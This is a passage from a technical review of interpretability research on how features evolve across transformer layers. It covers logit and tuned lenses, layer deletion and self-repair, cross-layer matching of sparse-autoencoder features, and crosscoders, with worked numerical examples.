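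Part of the abrupt change seen with the logit lens is therefore the representation drifting towards the output format. The tuned lens has the opposite weakness, because its learned map can supply some of the prediction. After one layer, it could predict well just by learning which tokens usually follow the current one.

Hu and colleagues used three measures to locate the transition in Qwen 2.5. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, with layers numbered from 0 and the fraction of total depth in brackets.

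| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

In the 14B model, the cosine turns positive 13 layers before the overlap passes its threshold, which suggests that the three measures don't mark a single event. The thresholds are partly arbitrary, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the measures are unstable. For a 1.5B model trained on another model's reasoning, the KL measure puts the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on two other benchmarks.

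### Stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, an earlier study by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), proposed dividing the network into four stages, based on experiments with GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models.

In the first stage, detokenization, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and combines the pieces of a word or name. For example, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds features that probes can read, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction. The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint of the model, where MLP neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens start to appear. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. In the last stage, residual sharpening,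 they are outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens.

The term "ensembling" reflects the idea that many neurons combine to predict the same token. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict from neuron activations whether a word would end in "-ing", and groups of neurons did better than any single one. Many components seem to share this step. The earlier stages also involve gradual work, since the researchers describe feature engineering as iterative. They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

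Lombardo and colleagues find three phases, defined by which directions in the residual stream their trained lenses use to read the prediction. In the first phase, about 20% of the depth, these directions shift and the streams spread over more dimensions. In the second, about 59% of the depth, the directions change little, while the eventual token's score rises relative to those of other tokens. In the third, the directions shift again, towards those the output matrix uses, and the vectors that layers add to the stream grow up to ten times longer. The evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't intervene on the models.

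### Do deeper models take smaller steps?

If layers only refine, a deeper model might make the same changes in smaller increments. Csordás and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 48-layer 14B model. For each of the 1,344 pairs of one layer from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's stream from the small model's, and measured the error relative to the length of the large model's actual stream. Layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model, matched best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

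The result shows only that the two models have similar representations at similar relative depths. Suppose both models identify Copenhagen a quarter of the way up, pass that result through the middle layers, and retrieve Denmark three-quarters of the way up. A map from a layer in one model to a layer in the other would work well unless the two layers were on opposite sides of a step. With thousands of features changing at different depths, the blocks of well-matched layers would blur into the same diagonal band. The two models also start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions, which helps explain the match at both ends of the band.

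The error measure also gives the most weight to whatever takes up most of the stream, so a computation that only the larger model performs, rarely and with a small write, would hardly affect it. Mapping writes instead of streams would be a more direct test, because it could show whether two neighbouring writes in the large model add up to one in the small model. The researchers also point out that the comparison rests on a single pair of models.

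Other measurements suggest that extra depth lengthens some parts of the network more than others. In Lombardo and colleagues' data for Qwen 2.5, each additional layer adds 0.89 of a layer to the second phase, 0.11 to the first and nothing to the third, so going from 28 to 48 layers would lengthen the second phase by about 18 layers. Hu and colleagues' logit lens results fit this. By the KL measure, the four models in the table have 5, 2, 6 and 5 layers above the transition, with no trend as depth increases. By the cosine measure, they have 7, 7, 15 and 17. Converting the answer into the output format seems to take a roughly fixed number of layers, while the work before it takes more layers in deeper models.

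### Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but performance collapsed when the first layer was changed or, in Pythia, when the last two were swapped. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

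Robustness to swapping suggests that neighbouring layers seldom need to run in a fixed order. Cross-layer superposition would predict this. But swapping neighbours is a poor test of whether steps that are far apart depend on their order. If layer 10 identifies the city and layer 25 retrieves the country, then after swapping layers 10 and 11, the network still identifies the city long before layer 25 uses it.

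Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the middle layers of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and the older BERT. They skipped a block of middle layers, ran the block in reverse or random order, or ran all its layers in parallel on the same input and averaged the results. Reversing, shuffling and parallelising all did less damage than skipping, so layers still contribute something useful when they receive unfamiliar input. Repeating a single layer, as described in the previous section, did the most damage. The middle layers can therefore use one another's outputs but perform different functions.

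The order of the layers still matters. When the layers ran in parallel, performance fell steeply on GSM8K and gradually on the other benchmarks. Parallel layers can't use each other's output. When the researchers averaged the outputs and fed the result back through the same layers, performance improved, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. One would expect this if some computations need several layers in sequence and each pass allows one more step.

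Pruning studies remove many layers at once. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed up to half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The same pruning disrupted next-token prediction, and scores on the math benchmark GSM8K and the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag fell with any amount of pruning. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly even when its probabilities are badly distorted, as long as it ranks the right letter above the others. The number of layers that seem unnecessary therefore depends heavily on the task.

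### When later layers compensate

Deleting a layer shows how well the network works without it, which can differ from what the layer normally contributes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer partly compensated. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and might be expected to cause such redundancy.

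They also found that late MLPs tend to reduce the score of the most likely token, which can partly compensate for a deleted layer even without a dedicated backup. Suppose one attention layer adds 3 to the score for "Denmark", other layers add another 3, and a late MLP subtracts half of the total it receives. The final score is 3. If an experimenter deletes the attention layer, the MLP receives 3 and subtracts only 1.5, so the final score is 1.5. The deletion lowers the score by 1.5, half of what the attention layer had added.

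*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) divides the repair that follows the removal of an attention head among later heads, later MLPs and the final normalisation. Normalisation can compensate because removing a write often shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining writes. If those writes give "Denmark" a score of 50, enlarging them by 2% adds 1. If the removed head had contributed 2, half of its effect would return without any other component responding. In Pythia-160M, attention and MLP run in parallel, so normalisation is the only possible source of repair for heads in the last layer.

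Balef and colleagues count self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, because layers with overlapping functions can replace one another. The repair from normalisation doesn't require this overlap, so a robust network doesn't necessarily work by small refinements. Deletion can also exaggerate a layer's importance. Lad and colleagues suggest that removing the first layer is so damaging partly because every later layer then receives input unlike any it received in training.

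Self-repair also affects how we interpret the skipping experiments on Llama, because later layers can compensate for a missing one only by changing what they write. Skipping a late layer changes later writes only slightly, so later layers can't be compensating much, which may be why the prediction suffers as much as it does. The large changes after an early layer is skipped are harder to interpret, because a later layer's write may change because the layer lost an input it needed or because it is compensating for the skipped layer.

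## Is the same feature found in layer after layer?

Removing a layer shows how much the network depends on everything that layer writes, but not what happens to any one concept. To follow a single concept, researchers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different layers. Because each SAE has its own numbering, they have to decide which latents match across layers, and their results depend heavily on how they match them.

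### Same direction or same inputs

Two latents can count as the same because they point in nearly the same direction or because they are active on the same texts. These criteria disagree when a feature rotates. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the Copenhagen feature has strengths 2, 1, 0 and 0 in four texts. At the lower layer, the direction (1, 0) encodes the city. The next layer rotates it to (0.6, 0.8) without changing its strength. The latents that detect the city at the two layers have identical activations, so their correlation is 1. But the cosine between their directions is 0.6, and a researcher who requires 0.7 would conclude that the feature had ended. After a second rotation of the same size, the cosine with the original direction would be −0.28.

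The table compares this case with two others. The lower latent always has direction (1, 0) and activations 2, 1, 0, 0.

| What the upper layer does | Upper latent's direction | Its activations | Cosine of directions | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the city's direction | (0.6, 0.8) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Erases the city and reuses its direction for another subject | (1, 0) | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | −0.82 |
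| Keeps the city and writes "Denmark" in the second entry | (0, 1) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a new feature occurs in the same texts as an old one, comparing activations can make a step in the computation look like a single feature persisting across layers. We can also take a new feature for an old one when we compare directions. Neither comparison shows that the lower latent causes the upper one to activate.

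### Matching by direction

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traces latents backwards through the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the stream after a layer, the researchers find the latent with the highest cosine similarity in each of three other dictionaries, which cover the stream before the layer, the attention write and the MLP write. If only the earlier stream has a close match, they infer relay, meaning that the feature was already there and passed through. If a sublayer has one too, the layer probably processed an existing feature. If only a sublayer has one, the feature is probably new. If none of the three has a close match, cosine similarity doesn't explain where the feature came from.

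They then checked whether the matched latents were active at the same token in stories, code, mathematics and general web text. The most common result was that none were active. The researchers suggest that some latents activate sporadically or that some matches were wrong. From about layer 16, a growing share of latents had an active match only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the MLP write. This suggests that fewer new features appear near the top of the network. However, which matches were active could vary from token to token for the same latent.

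Repeating the search layer by layer produces a chain, which Laptev and colleagues call a flow graph. The chain for a layer-12 latent that detects London leads back to latents about fashion, and Laptev and colleagues conclude that the London latent retains the meaning of its predecessors. Chalnev and colleagues had already found that adding a large multiple of the London direction to the stream made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. This steering result supports an overlap between the London and fashion directions, but not the claim that the model builds the London latent from the fashion latents, because two associated subjects could share part of a direction without either producing the other.

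A longer example starts from a layer-24 latent for particle physics, and its predecessors at layers 8 to 16 are all labeled as related to the same topic. At layer 7, the chain's latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent about datasets, but only 0.30 with its closest match in the earlier stream, a latent about dark matter experiments. At lower layers, the labels include survey data and, at layer 0, neglect or care in families. A search for the closest match always returns a latent, so the chain would reach layer 0 even if the feature were absent from the early layers.

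A cutoff prevents this but can split a chain of related latents. In one of their steering experiments, the researchers ended chains where the cosine with the earlier stream fell below 0.5. In the physics chain, the cosine is 0.48 at layer 17, so the feature would begin there under that rule, although the latents on both sides of the break concern particle physics.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match all the latents of two layers at once by looking for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the SAEs' weights. They first adjust for scale, because a latent in these SAEs is active only when its input exceeds a learned threshold, and thresholds grow with depth, as the residual stream does. They multiply each latent's output direction by its threshold and divide its input weights by the same number, which leaves the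 reconstruction unchanged. Two latents with the same output direction but thresholds of 2 and 8 then have output vectors of lengths 2 and 8, so they no longer match perfectly.

This method gives every latent a partner, so it can't show where a latent begins or ends. The researchers instead used a language model to judge whether the partners' text labels meant the same thing. In Gemma 2, almost no pairs had labels with the same meaning in the early layers, but the share rose after layer 10. The researchers also matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of later layers. The labels gradually became less similar, but the similarity remained significant for about five layers.

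The poor matches in early layers may come from the SAEs. On average, 141 latents are active per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, so these SAEs divide similar information among very different numbers of latents. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active latents, the matched latents predicted the next layer's residual stream better.

In another test, they skipped a layer and replaced its output by activating the partners of the lower layer's latents. This did little damage above layer 10. But passing on the lower layer's SAE reconstruction worked at least as well, so the test mainly confirms that neighbouring streams are similar. Laptev and colleagues also found that one-to-one matching predicted layer 15 from layer 14 less accurately than pairing each latent with the one of highest cosine similarity, which lets several latents share a partner.

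### Matching by activation

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and correlated the activations of every pair of SAE latents in neighbouring layers. They chose correlation after briefly trying cosine similarity, which they found less useful, and noted that the stream's organisation might change with depth. They counted a latent as persisting if its correlation with at least one of the 24,576 latents in the next layer was 0.95 or higher. More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

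One latent that did persist detects the word "panic". From layer 0 to layer 5, its correlation with its successor stayed between 0.96 and 0.99. GPT-3.5, which wrote the labels, described it as detecting panic and anxiety at layer 0 but urgency or crisis at layer 4. Labels can therefore change when the activations barely do, which is a problem for any method that uses labels to judge whether two latents match.

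The researchers looked for combinations of earlier latents that could account for a new one. A layer-2 latent for Estonia was active almost only when two layer-1 latents were both active. One of these responds to places in the Baltic region, and the other to people in legal matters and to place names, especially Estonian ones. The researchers compare this to an AND gate, which would be a small step of computation. But an AND gate must also switch on whenever both inputs are on, and they measured only whether the inputs were on when the output was. One of the inputs already responds to Estonia, so the layer-2 latent may just be a cleaner version of that input.

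The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.95 by reading the labels of pairs near a series of candidate values and judging whether they were equivalent. This cutoff is strict. If two latents measure the same unchanged feature, each with independent noise whose standard deviation is a quarter of the feature's, their correlation is 1/(1 + 0.25²) = 0.94, and both count as unmatched.

The studies also found different trends with depth. In GPT-2, matches by activation became rarer in the later layers, while in Gemma 2, both studies that matched features by direction found more continuity in the later layers. The studies used different models, dictionaries, cutoffs and matching criteria, any of which could explain the difference.

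### One dictionary for every layer

Training a single dictionary on all layers removes the need to match latents between layers, because each latent keeps the same index and direction throughout. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for the 12 layers of BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. For each latent, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at every layer. These averages changed smoothly from layer to layer. Latents that peaked early weakened gradually but continued to the last layer, and those that peaked late had built up gradually.

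One of the clearest examples of a recognisable feature being gradually refined is a latent that came to detect "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". At layer 0, the words that activated it most included other senses of "left". By layer 2 most were the verb, and by layer 4 all were. Its layer 4 activation alone separated the verb from other uses about as accurately as a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

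But the same direction can mean different things at different layers. Another latent detects unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" at layer 8, but responds to numbers and parentheses at layers 4 and 6. The curves also pool different tokens at each layer, so a latent could produce a smooth curve even if it was never active at more than one layer for the same token.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They mostly used Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The shared SAE reconstructed the layers about as well as SAEs they trained on single layers. Because the stream preserves information by default, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. But for a given token, a latent was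 often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token.

To measure this, they treated a latent's activations across layers as a probability distribution. If a latent has activation 3 at layer 5 and 1 at layer 6, the layer index L is 5 with probability 0.75 and 6 with probability 0.25. They then computed

single-token share = E[Var(L | latent, token)] / E[Var(L | latent)]

The share is the average variance over layers for one latent at one token, divided by the average variance for one latent when all tokens are pooled. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, with equal strength. The variance is 0 for each token and 9 for the two together, so the share is 0. If the latent is instead equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 for both tokens, both variances are 4 and the share is 1.

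The single-token share was about 1–10%. With all tokens pooled, a latent's spread across layers was 54–88% of the total spread over all latents, and this share broadly increased with model size. Latents therefore have no fixed layer, but on any one token, a latent tends to be active in only a few layers.

Because variance squares distances, a share of a few per cent can still correspond to several layers. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, the total variance is about 48. If the pooled figure is 70% and the single-token share is 5%, the average single-token variance is about 1.7, roughly that of a latent active at four or five consecutive layers. The same average could also come from many latents active at one layer and a few that last much longer. On the researchers' example sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", a large proportion of latents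 were active at only one layer.

### Does drift explain the short appearances?

If a feature's direction rotates from layer to layer, a latent with a fixed direction soon stops detecting it, and a different latent detects it instead. To correct for this, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to convert every layer's residual stream to the final layer's format before training the shared SAE on three Pythia models. They expected this to make latents active at more layers.

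The single-token share rose, but the spread with all tokens pooled fell to 37–41% of the total. That fall explains part of the rise, because the share is measured relative to the pooled spread. If the pooled spread drops from 70% to 40% of the total while the spread for individual tokens stays the same, a share of 5% becomes almost 9%. The researchers describe the findings as qualitatively similar to those without the correction.

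This doesn't rule out drift. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, and that training doesn't push it to align features that matter little for the prediction. A crosscoder allows a more direct measurement because it gives each latent a separate direction at every layer.

The researchers also checked whether the shared SAE had learned several copies of each latent for use at different layers. They compared the cosine similarities between its latents with those of random vectors and of noisy copies. Few pairs of latents were as similar as the noisy copies. But this test finds only copies that point in similar directions. If a feature rotates by 80 degrees, the latents for its old and new directions look unrelated.

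Even without drift, a latent can switch off while its feature remains. The SAE rescales its input and keeps only the 32 most active latents for each vector. In the first section's example, later layers add information on other subjects, which halves the Copenhagen component's share of the stream without altering the component itself. Once 32 other latents have larger activations, the SAE sets the Copenhagen latent to zero. Lawson and colleagues also name growing changes to the stream as a possible obstacle, alongside drift.

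### What the dictionaries add

SAEs can learn different features even when they are trained on the same layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with the same model and data but different random seeds, which set the initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, like the one Lawson and colleagues used, depended more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

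This gives a baseline for comparisons between layers. Suppose 27% of latents have a match in the next layer, and 30% have a match in a second SAE for the same layer. The change of layer then accounts for a loss of only three percentage points, so the 27% isn't good evidence that the network replaces most of its features. The baseline has to come from the same model, type of SAE and matching rule, so the 30% from Llama can't be applied directly to the results for GPT-2 or Gemma.

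The latents that don't reappear may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. Counting every latent equally therefore exaggerates how much changes.

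Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents reflect low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across SAEs, but that each SAE splits these subspaces into different directions. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other is 0.71. If these SAEs came from neighbouring layers, two features would seem to end at the first layer and two new ones to begin at the next.

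Splitting has a similar effect. Suppose one layer's SAE has a single latent for Estonia, while the next layer's SAE has separate latents for Estonian politics and Estonian sport, each active on half of the texts that activate the original. The correlation between the original latent and either of the new ones is about 0.71, far below 0.95, even if the network has changed nothing. Balcells and colleagues report a latent for "evidence" in law, economics and science at layer 2, and a more specialised one for evidence in court at layer 4. This could be because the network refined the concept or because the layer 4 SAE divided it more finely.

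An SAE can also miss a feature, leaving it in the reconstruction error. To test this, Balcells and colleagues looked for the directions of latents that had disappeared in the error of the next layer's SAE. They found no sign of them and suggest that the features had split or merged. But the test uses the old direction, so it could miss a feature that had rotated.

### Testing the matches

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how many causal connections a direction-based search would miss. In Pythia-160M, they looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream after layer 7 and a latent in layer 8's MLP write together predict a target latent in the stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the target. Of 262,735 candidate combinations, 38,125 had a strong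 effect, meaning a change of at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these, neither source latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. With a cutoff of 0.4, the figure was 62%.

When the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, removal had a strong effect 70% of the time. A close match is useful evidence of a connection, but its absence is only weak evidence against one. In a preliminary test on Gemma 3 4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations, the share of strong effects that occurred without a cosine of at least 0.7 was lower, at 54%.

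These percentages count combinations, not features, so a target with many small influences is counted many times. Rare latents may also meet the definition of a strong effect easily. If a latent has activation 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation over all tokens is 0.1, so a change from 10 to 9.8 would count as strong. The experiment also removes only MLP writes, so it shows what changes a latent at layer 8 but doesn't measure how much of it the skip connection carried over from layer 7.

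Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compare layers without pairing latents. In *ReSAE*, they fit a linear map with an offset to predict a later layer's stream from an earlier layer's, then train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the map explained much of the later stream, even when the layers were several apart, though it explained less as the distance grew. Ordinary SAEs therefore use much of their capacity to relearn information from earlier layers.

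The researchers compared the two kinds of SAE by replacing the streams at four layers of Pythia with their reconstructions. The new SAEs recovered 78–86% of the streams' variance, less than the 82–90% recovered by the other kind. But the new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better when every SAE received the stream from an unaltered run. When each replacement affected the input to the next, the new SAEs did better only with at least 160 active latents per layer.

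A linear map can follow a feature through any rotation, so drift in its direction doesn't count as new information here. But the map can also predict some of a layer's computation. If a layer writes "Denmark" in proportion to the strength of "Copenhagen", the map learns to predict "Denmark" from "Copenhagen", and the later SAE no longer has to explain the new feature.

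## Does a dictionary trained on all layers at once find concepts that span them?

Each latent in a crosscoder has one activation per token, shared by all layers, and a separate direction at every layer. A latent can therefore follow a feature whose direction rotates, as long as the feature is present for the same tokens at each layer. A single SAE shared by all layers loses track of such a feature. A crosscoder also needs no rule for matching latents across layers, which comparing separate SAEs requires.

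### How a crosscoder works

The basic version that Lindsey and colleagues describe reads the stream at all layers for one token. Latent i has the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(1)·h(1) + eᵢ(2)·h(2) + … + eᵢ(L)·h(L) + βᵢ)

and the rebuilt stream at each layer l is

ĥ(l) = b(l) + f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + …

Here eᵢ(l) is the direction that latent i reads at layer l, and dᵢ(l) is the vector it contributes to the reconstruction of that layer. The length of dᵢ(l), called the decoder norm, measures how much the latent contributes there per unit of activation. Training minimises

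loss = Σₗ ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(L)‖)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The researchers first rescale the activations of each layer so that all layers count about equally.

In the previous section, one layer rotated the Copenhagen feature from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), so a search by direction could miss the match. A single crosscoder latent can represent the feature in both layers, with d(1) = (1, 0) and d(2) = (0.6, 0.8).

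Training favours merging latents across layers because the number of latents is limited, and one latent that covers three layers frees two others. The sparsity penalty doesn't add to this incentive, since a latent with a decoder norm of 1 at each of three layers adds 3λ to the loss per unit of activation, the same as three single-layer latents combined. Summing the norms this way makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating the three vectors as one long vector, with length √3 ≈ 1.73, which would reduce the merged latent's penalty to 1.73λ. They preferred summing the norms, partly because it is better at revealing features specific to a few layers.

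### Results from an 18-layer model

In their preliminary note, Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each of its latents needs weights for every layer, so training it takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the whole crosscoder. At large budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearer advantage was that it needed fewer active latents to describe the whole model, because one latent could replace a chain of similar ones.

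The researchers conclude that the layers contain a lot of redundant structure, but layers that simply pass features along would produce this redundancy too. According to Gahtan and colleagues, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) found a nearly perfect linear relationship between the streams at adjacent layers, with a similarity above 0.99 that drops substantially when the part carried by the skip connection is removed. A shared latent saves as many duplicates when one layer writes a feature and the rest pass it on as when several layers build the feature together.

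Lindsey and colleagues also restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss fell fairly steadily. If most features lasted about four layers, widening the window beyond that should have helped little. The steady improvement suggests that features persist over many different distances.

### Why decoder norms rise and fade

In a sample of 50 randomly chosen latents, most had decoder norms that peaked at one layer and declined before and after it, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many had substantial norms at most or all layers.

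A gradual rise fits both cross-layer superposition and a single step followed by amplification (see the first section). Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit analysis would be needed to tell them apart.

A crosscoder can also make sudden steps look gradual, because each latent has one set of decoder norms for all tokens. Lawson and colleagues found that the layer at which a latent is active varies from token to token. Suppose the network adds a "Copenhagen" feature at full strength in a single layer, which is layer 4, 6, 8 or 10, each for a quarter of the texts. If the latent has activation 1 on all of them, the best-fitting decoder has a norm of 0.25 after layer 4, 0.5 after layer 6, 0.75 after layer 8 and 1 after layer 10. Lawson and colleagues began with a design like the crosscoder and abandoned it partly because it gives no separate activation for each layer.

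The decline after the peak may come from rescaling each layer. When later writes double the length of the stream, as in the first section's example, rescaling halves the Copenhagen component and therefore its decoder norm, even though no layer has changed the component.

The sparsity penalty can exaggerate both the rise and the decline. If a latent is either off or active at 1, and a feature's true length at some layer is x, the best decoder norm d minimises (x − d)² + λd, so it equals x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, true lengths of 2, 1 and 0.4 give decoder norms of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the feature seems absent from the third layer.

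*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers, using the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. With the penalty that Lindsey and colleagues used, 3,176 latents had almost no decoder norm for the original model and seemed to represent concepts new to the chat model. For most of these latents, though, the original model also contained related information, either in the reconstruction error or spread over other latents. The problem largely disappeared with BatchTopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the most active latents in each batch of tokens. The experiment didn't compare layers, but the same penalty could also hide a weak feature at a layer.

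### Does a changing direction mean a changing feature?

Lindsey and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder directions across layers. Most directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the decoder norm remained high. Some latents kept a fairly stable direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. The researchers infer that these features are "not simply passively relayed via residual connections".

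Relay alone can't rotate a direction, so later layers must be writing something related to the feature, but they may leave the feature itself unchanged. Suppose an early layer writes Copenhagen as (1, 0), and a later layer adds (0, 1), meaning "capital city", whenever Copenhagen is present. If both are active for the same texts, one latent can represent them, with decoder vectors (1, 0) at the lower layer and (1, 1) at the upper one. The cosine between these vectors is 0.71, even though the Copenhagen component is the same in both.

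If the later layer writes "Denmark" instead, the crosscoder may still represent the city and the country as one feature whose direction drifts. Matching features by activation has the same weakness. The drift is therefore good evidence that layers do more than pass the stream along unchanged, but not that they rotate an existing concept. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the vectors before and after a single MLP, which tests this more directly.

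### How many layers does a latent depend on?

A decoder norm shows where a latent contributes to the reconstruction, but not which layers determine its activation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured these separately. For each latent, they define

norm coherence = sum of its decoder norms / largest decoder norm

functional coherence = [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(L)] / largest S(l)

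S(l) is the average relative change in the latent's activation when layer l's vector in the crosscoder's input is replaced with zeros. Both measures range from 1, if only one layer contributes, to L, if all layers contribute equally.

Suppose a Copenhagen latent covers four layers, with decoder norms of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Its norm coherence is 3.6. The same layers contribute 5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to its activation of 6. Removing the first layer's vector lowers the activation to 1, a relative change of 0.83, while removing each of the others in turn causes relative changes of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The functional coherence is only 1.2 because the activation depends almost entirely on the first layer, even though the latent helps reconstruct all four.

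Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and two Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder averaged above 7 in norm coherence but about 2 in functional coherence. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

The first of these numbers may be weak evidence about the network. Before training, each decoder vector consists of 1,024 random numbers, and the lengths of such vectors vary by only about 2%, so an untrained crosscoder would already have a norm coherence of about 7.8. These crosscoders use BatchTopK, with no penalty to shrink decoder norms, so the norms of rarely active latents might keep much of their initial evenness. This and the narrower range of layers could explain why the norms are so even here but had clear peaks in the 18-layer model.

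### Sharing weights and hiding layers

Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways to encourage latents to use more layers. One change links the weights of different layers. In a standard crosscoder, the weight for stream entry j, latent i and layer l is a separate number. In the new version, called an fmxcoder, it is computed as

E[j, i, l] = Tr(AⱼBᵢCₗ)

where A, B and C are small learned matrices and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of their product. Changing Bᵢ alters latent i at every layer, and changing Cₗ alters every latent at layer l. In Pythia-410M, each of the eight layer matrices has only 189 entries, and all 16,384 latents share them. The decoder has the same structure with its own matrices. The total number of weights is about the same as in the standard crosscoder.

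The other change is random layer masking. For each training token, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, but the crosscoder must still rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer, since 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. When a layer is masked, latents that read only that layer fail, while those that also read others lose only part of their input.

To test whether latents detected useful concepts, the researchers chose the best latent for each class in six classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Reconstruction errors, in brackets, are comparable only within a row.

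| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 (0.53) | 67.6 (0.64) | 78.3 (0.32) | 73.5 (0.33) |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 (0.03) | 47.4 (0.05) | 74.3 (0.03) | 68.1 (0.03) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 (0.22) | 47.0 (0.31) | 78.4 (0.22) | 71.2 (0.23) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 (1.58) | 51.2 (3.29) | 81.9 (2.03) | 73.0 (2.07) |

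Compared with the standard crosscoder, the fmxcoder raised F1 by roughly 10 to 30 points and reduced reconstruction error by 25–50%. The largest F1 gains came without masking, but functional coherence in Pythia-410M remained at about 2 in that setting. Adding masking roughly doubled it, while F1 fell by 4 to 9 points across the four models. Concept detection therefore improved because of weight sharing rather than because latents depended on more layers.

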